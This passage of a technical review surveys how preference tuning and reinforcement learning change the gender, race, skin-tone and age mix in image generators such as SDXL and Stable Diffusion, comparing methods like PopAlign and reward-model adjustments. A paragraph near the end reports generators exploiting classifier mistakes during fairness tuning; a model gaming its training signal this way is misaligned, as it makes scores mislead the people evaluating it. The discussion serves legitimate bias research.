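| SDXL after DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 63 / 37 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

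The first two rows are a rare direct comparison of an image generator before and after tuning on human preferences. The DPO version, tuned on Pick-a-Pic, produced pictures closer to gender balance than the base model's, but the racial mix barely changed. This is evidence that preference tuning doesn't always make group shares less even. The gender result also fits Pick-a-Pic's weak preference for women if SDXL drew mostly men for these prompts, but the distances don't show which gender's share grew.

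Part of the change could be a labeling error. In the study by Doh and colleagues, DeepFace missed about half of the women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated, and it might miss fewer if DPO made women look more conventionally feminine.

PopAlign brought both versions of SDXL much closer to balance. CADS, a sampling method meant to increase variety in general, reduced the race distance only to 0.641, which suggests that general variety doesn't ensure a varied mix of people.

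Supervised fine-tuning on the same balanced pictures improved balance less than PopAlign did, and it made the images match their prompts much less well. A small simulation by Li and colleagues suggests one reason. Their base distribution had three clusters. Two represented a common and a rare group of people, and the third represented an unrelated subject, such as trees, that the tuning data left out. Both methods evened out the two groups, but only PopAlign kept the third cluster.

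### A reward for varied skin tones

A developer can also reward balance during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2 at the image-sharing company Pinterest. They captioned 240 million pictures of people automatically, dropped captions that mentioned race or ethnicity, and used the rest as prompts. For each prompt, the generator drew 16 pictures, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories. All 16 pictures received the same reward:

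$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\hat p_k - \tfrac14\right)^2}$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the share of pictures in category $k$. The best possible reward is zero, with four pictures in each category. Even a perfectly balanced generator would usually miss it, because it draws each picture independently. Its average distance from an even split would be about 0.2.

Giving every image in a batch the same reward also makes learning noisy. An image of a dark-skinned person in an otherwise light-skinned batch gets the same low reward as the other images. Rare skin tones become more common only because, over many batches, they appear more often in the varied ones, which get higher rewards.

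In portraits of people in 100 occupations, the average distance from an even split fell from 0.556 to 0.453. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for individual occupations, but in their example pictures, dentists and judges go from mostly light-skinned to a mix of skin tones.

They also trained separate models on ImageReward and on a reward for drawing the right objects, and one model on all three rewards together. The table averages skin-tone results over the occupations and a second set of prompts about people. The last column estimates Simpson's index from the average distance, with a maximum of 0.75.

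| Training reward | ImageReward score | Distance from an even skin-tone mix | Approximate Simpson's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.567 | 0.43 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 | 0.32 |
| Correct objects | 0.304 | 0.575 | 0.42 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.479 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.499 | 0.50 |

The ImageReward row is the most direct evidence so far that preference tuning can narrow who appears in an image generator's pictures. Training with the object reward used the same algorithm and barely moved the distance, so reinforcement learning alone probably didn't cause the narrowing. This is only a partial control, because its prompts named objects such as apples and backpacks, so training was less likely to change how the model draws people.

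The direction of the change is less certain, since the distance doesn't show which skin tones became more common. ImageReward tuning also gave the pictures more vivid colors and higher contrast, which could affect a skin-tone classifier. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found that noise optimization for ImageReward turned most non-White people White, so a real shift towards lighter skin is plausible.

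In this experiment, training on all three rewards kept 84 percent of the gain in ImageReward and 77 percent of the gain in skin-tone balance.

### Choosing a target other than equality

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that can target any mix of people, not just an even split. It generates a batch of pictures, classifies the faces, and works out which ones would need the least change for the batch to match the target. It then trains the generator to make those changes while keeping the pictures otherwise similar to the originals.

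"Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness" tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. It measured bias as the difference in share between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. Balancing gender and race together lowered gender bias from 0.67 to 0.16, equivalent to moving from about an 84/16 split to 58/42, and racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09. The effect was weaker on prompts with varied styles and contexts outside the training template, where racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

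Balancing one trait can make another less balanced. When Shen and colleagues targeted race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they targeted gender and race, the share of people classified as old fell from 20.2 to 14.7 percent. Adding a target of 25 percent old people raised that share to 24.8 percent without undoing the other gains. They set the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met the overall targets with young White women and old Black men.

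More recent papers, including *HoloFair* (2026) and *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), use newer forms of reinforcement learning to aim for a balanced or representative mix of people.

### Changing the reward model

Developers could instead keep their usual training method and change the reward model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* tests this by training one reward model to prefer women and another to prefer men. Each learned from 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures, in which one picture showed a man and the other showed a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same activity. The picture of the woman was always marked as preferred for the first model, and the picture of the man for the second. The training data also included 537,660 ordinary pairs from HPDv2.

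Tuning the video generator on the woman-preferring model lowered its gender score from 0.80 to 0.31, which means the share of men fell from 90 to 65 percent. Tuning it on the man-preferring model raised the score to 0.96, or 98 percent men.

The researchers chose not to train a neutral reward model. They argue that because the video generator already depicts mostly men, a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance. They are right that a neutral reward would not favor depicting more women, but "reinforce" is probably too strong. With a KL penalty, training on a neutral reward would in the ideal case leave the share of men at its original 90 percent, though the pull towards common outcomes that Sinha and colleagues describe could raise it.

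A reward that adds the same bonus for women on every prompt makes the split more uneven where most of the people depicted are already women. Under the tilted formula, the bonus that produces an even split is $b$ times the log odds of a man, so it depends on the prompt. If 90 percent of a model's mechanics are men, that bonus multiplies the odds of a woman by 9. Applied to nurses who are already 80 percent women, the same bonus would make them 97 percent women.

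The paper's breakdown by activity highlights baking and sweeping, both stereotyped as women's work, among the activities that shifted towards women, so the contrast between activities may have grown. The researchers suggest looking for the best mixture of man-preferring and woman-preferring data, but a single mixture would apply the same average preference to every prompt. Preferring whichever gender the base model draws less often for each activity would address this.

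The strength of such a correction is also hard to predict. On still images, the new reward model's preference for women was more than seven times HPSv2.1's, yet tuning on HPSv2.1 moved the gender score further, to 0.23.

Mannering and colleagues try to remove a preference instead of adding an opposite one. They replace each score $S$ with

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. They fit the two constants by balancing two goals: making attractiveness uninformative about the new score, and changing the original scores as little as possible. For each combination of generator and reward model, they used 1,000 pictures for fitting and 9,000 for testing.

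For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations, the remaining correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.11. Subtracting the best straight-line fit would have brought the correlation to zero on the pictures used for the fit, so much of what remains probably results from keeping the scores close to the originals.

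Even a small correlation can matter once training amplifies it. Suppose scores and attractiveness follow bell curves and $b$ is a quarter of a standard deviation of the score. The tilted distribution then raises average attractiveness by 1.3 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.33, and by 0.36 if it is 0.09. That reduction would be a large improvement, but Mannering and colleagues didn't retrain a generator with the adjusted scores. During training, a generator might learn to draw faces that are attractive in ways that raise the reward model's score but not the attractiveness predictor's. The adjustment also wouldn't necessarily remove preferences for particular ages or races.

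### A cultural test that rewards one group

*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026) includes a test described as "cultural representation", which measures movement towards one group rather than variety. The paper's method, MaPO, resembles DPO but does not use a frozen copy of the base model. It trains the generator to reproduce the preferred pictures and to fit them better than the rejected ones.

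The cultural test used FLUX.1 Schnell to build preference pairs that favor East Asian facial features, then tuned SDXL on them. Two vision-language models scored the results on a ten-point scale. MaPO's scores rose steadily as the training set grew, and ordinary DPO's rose more slowly.

The experiment shows that preference data can steer which people a generator draws. But its test doesn't measure variety, since a model that drew only East Asian people might score very well. The test also focuses on faces, whereas the complaints about cultural depictions in *Back to the Communities* were often about clothes and settings.

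### Who decides the mix

Whether a racial mix is even depends on how people are grouped. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one group because their classifiers had trouble telling some of the original categories apart. An even split among their four groups gives those three populations a combined 25 percent of the pictures, while an even split among PopAlign's six groups would give them 50 percent. White people make up a third of Wang and colleagues' preferred pictures, but a model could meet Shen and colleagues' racial target without depicting any White people.

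*From Preferences to Prejudice* describes parity as a diagnostic benchmark, not as a claim about how the world is or should be. That is reasonable for an audit, but the paper also calls movement towards parity more equitable when it evaluates the woman-preferring reward. Developers who train a model towards a benchmark need to justify that benchmark as a target.

Defenders can reply that every generator has some mix of people, so leaving it alone means accepting whatever the training data and reward model produce. Shen and colleagues add that perceptions of fairness vary with context, which is why they let the user define the target. This is a good argument for making the choice explicit, but it doesn't settle who should make it. The same tools can also narrow the mix, and Li and colleagues warn that someone could change the preference data to produce only light-skinned people.

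PopAlign treats every prompt without a stated gender or race as neutral, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could misrepresent facts for historical prompts, such as one for a US president in the 1800s. They avoided such prompts, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Their model does follow explicit requests, with the right gender and race in 98.0 percent of pictures, compared with 99.8 percent for SDXL. But a developer would also need some way to recognize prompts that restrict who should appear without naming a group.

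Relying on classifiers is risky in training as well as in measurement, because a generator can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes. When Shen and colleagues tuned the image network itself, the generator sometimes produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people would assign to the other. Skin texture also got worse. Tuning only the text encoder reduced these problems. Shen and colleagues also used separately trained classifiers for evaluation, which makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting one classifier's mistakes.

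All these methods that target gender treat it as binary. PopAlign's filter may make this worse, because removing images of people whose gender is unclear teaches the model to draw clearly masculine men and clearly feminine women. Li and colleagues propose having people choose pictures over several rounds to capture identities that classifiers miss, but leave collecting this data to future work because of the cost.

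The loss of quality seems manageable. On ordinary user prompts, PopAlign lowered SDXL's HPSv2 score from 36.2 to 35.4 and left the DPO version's score at 37.2. Human judges who compared sets of five pictures generally found PopAlign fairer than SDXL and similar in quality. Pushing harder for balance lowers the score more. One setting reduced the race distance from 0.258 to 0.222 but lowered the HPSv2 score on neutral prompts from 25.9 to 23.7. Some of that drop may not reflect worse pictures, since HPSv2 can score equally good pictures differently depending on who is in them.

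A model can also depict groups in balanced shares but show little variety within each group. PopAlign's preferred pictures come from prompts such as "Asian male engineer", so the model learns from the way SDXL already depicts Asian men. In AlDahoul and colleagues' examples, SDXL's Middle Eastern men all had beards. Training on such pictures could give Middle Eastern men a fair share of the engineers while making nearly all of them bearded. Shen and colleagues' method carries a related risk, because it keeps faces realistic by pulling them towards the closest match in two photo collections, one of which contains only celebrities.

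The main results of these studies measure how often groups appear, so they can't show whether variety within the groups fell.
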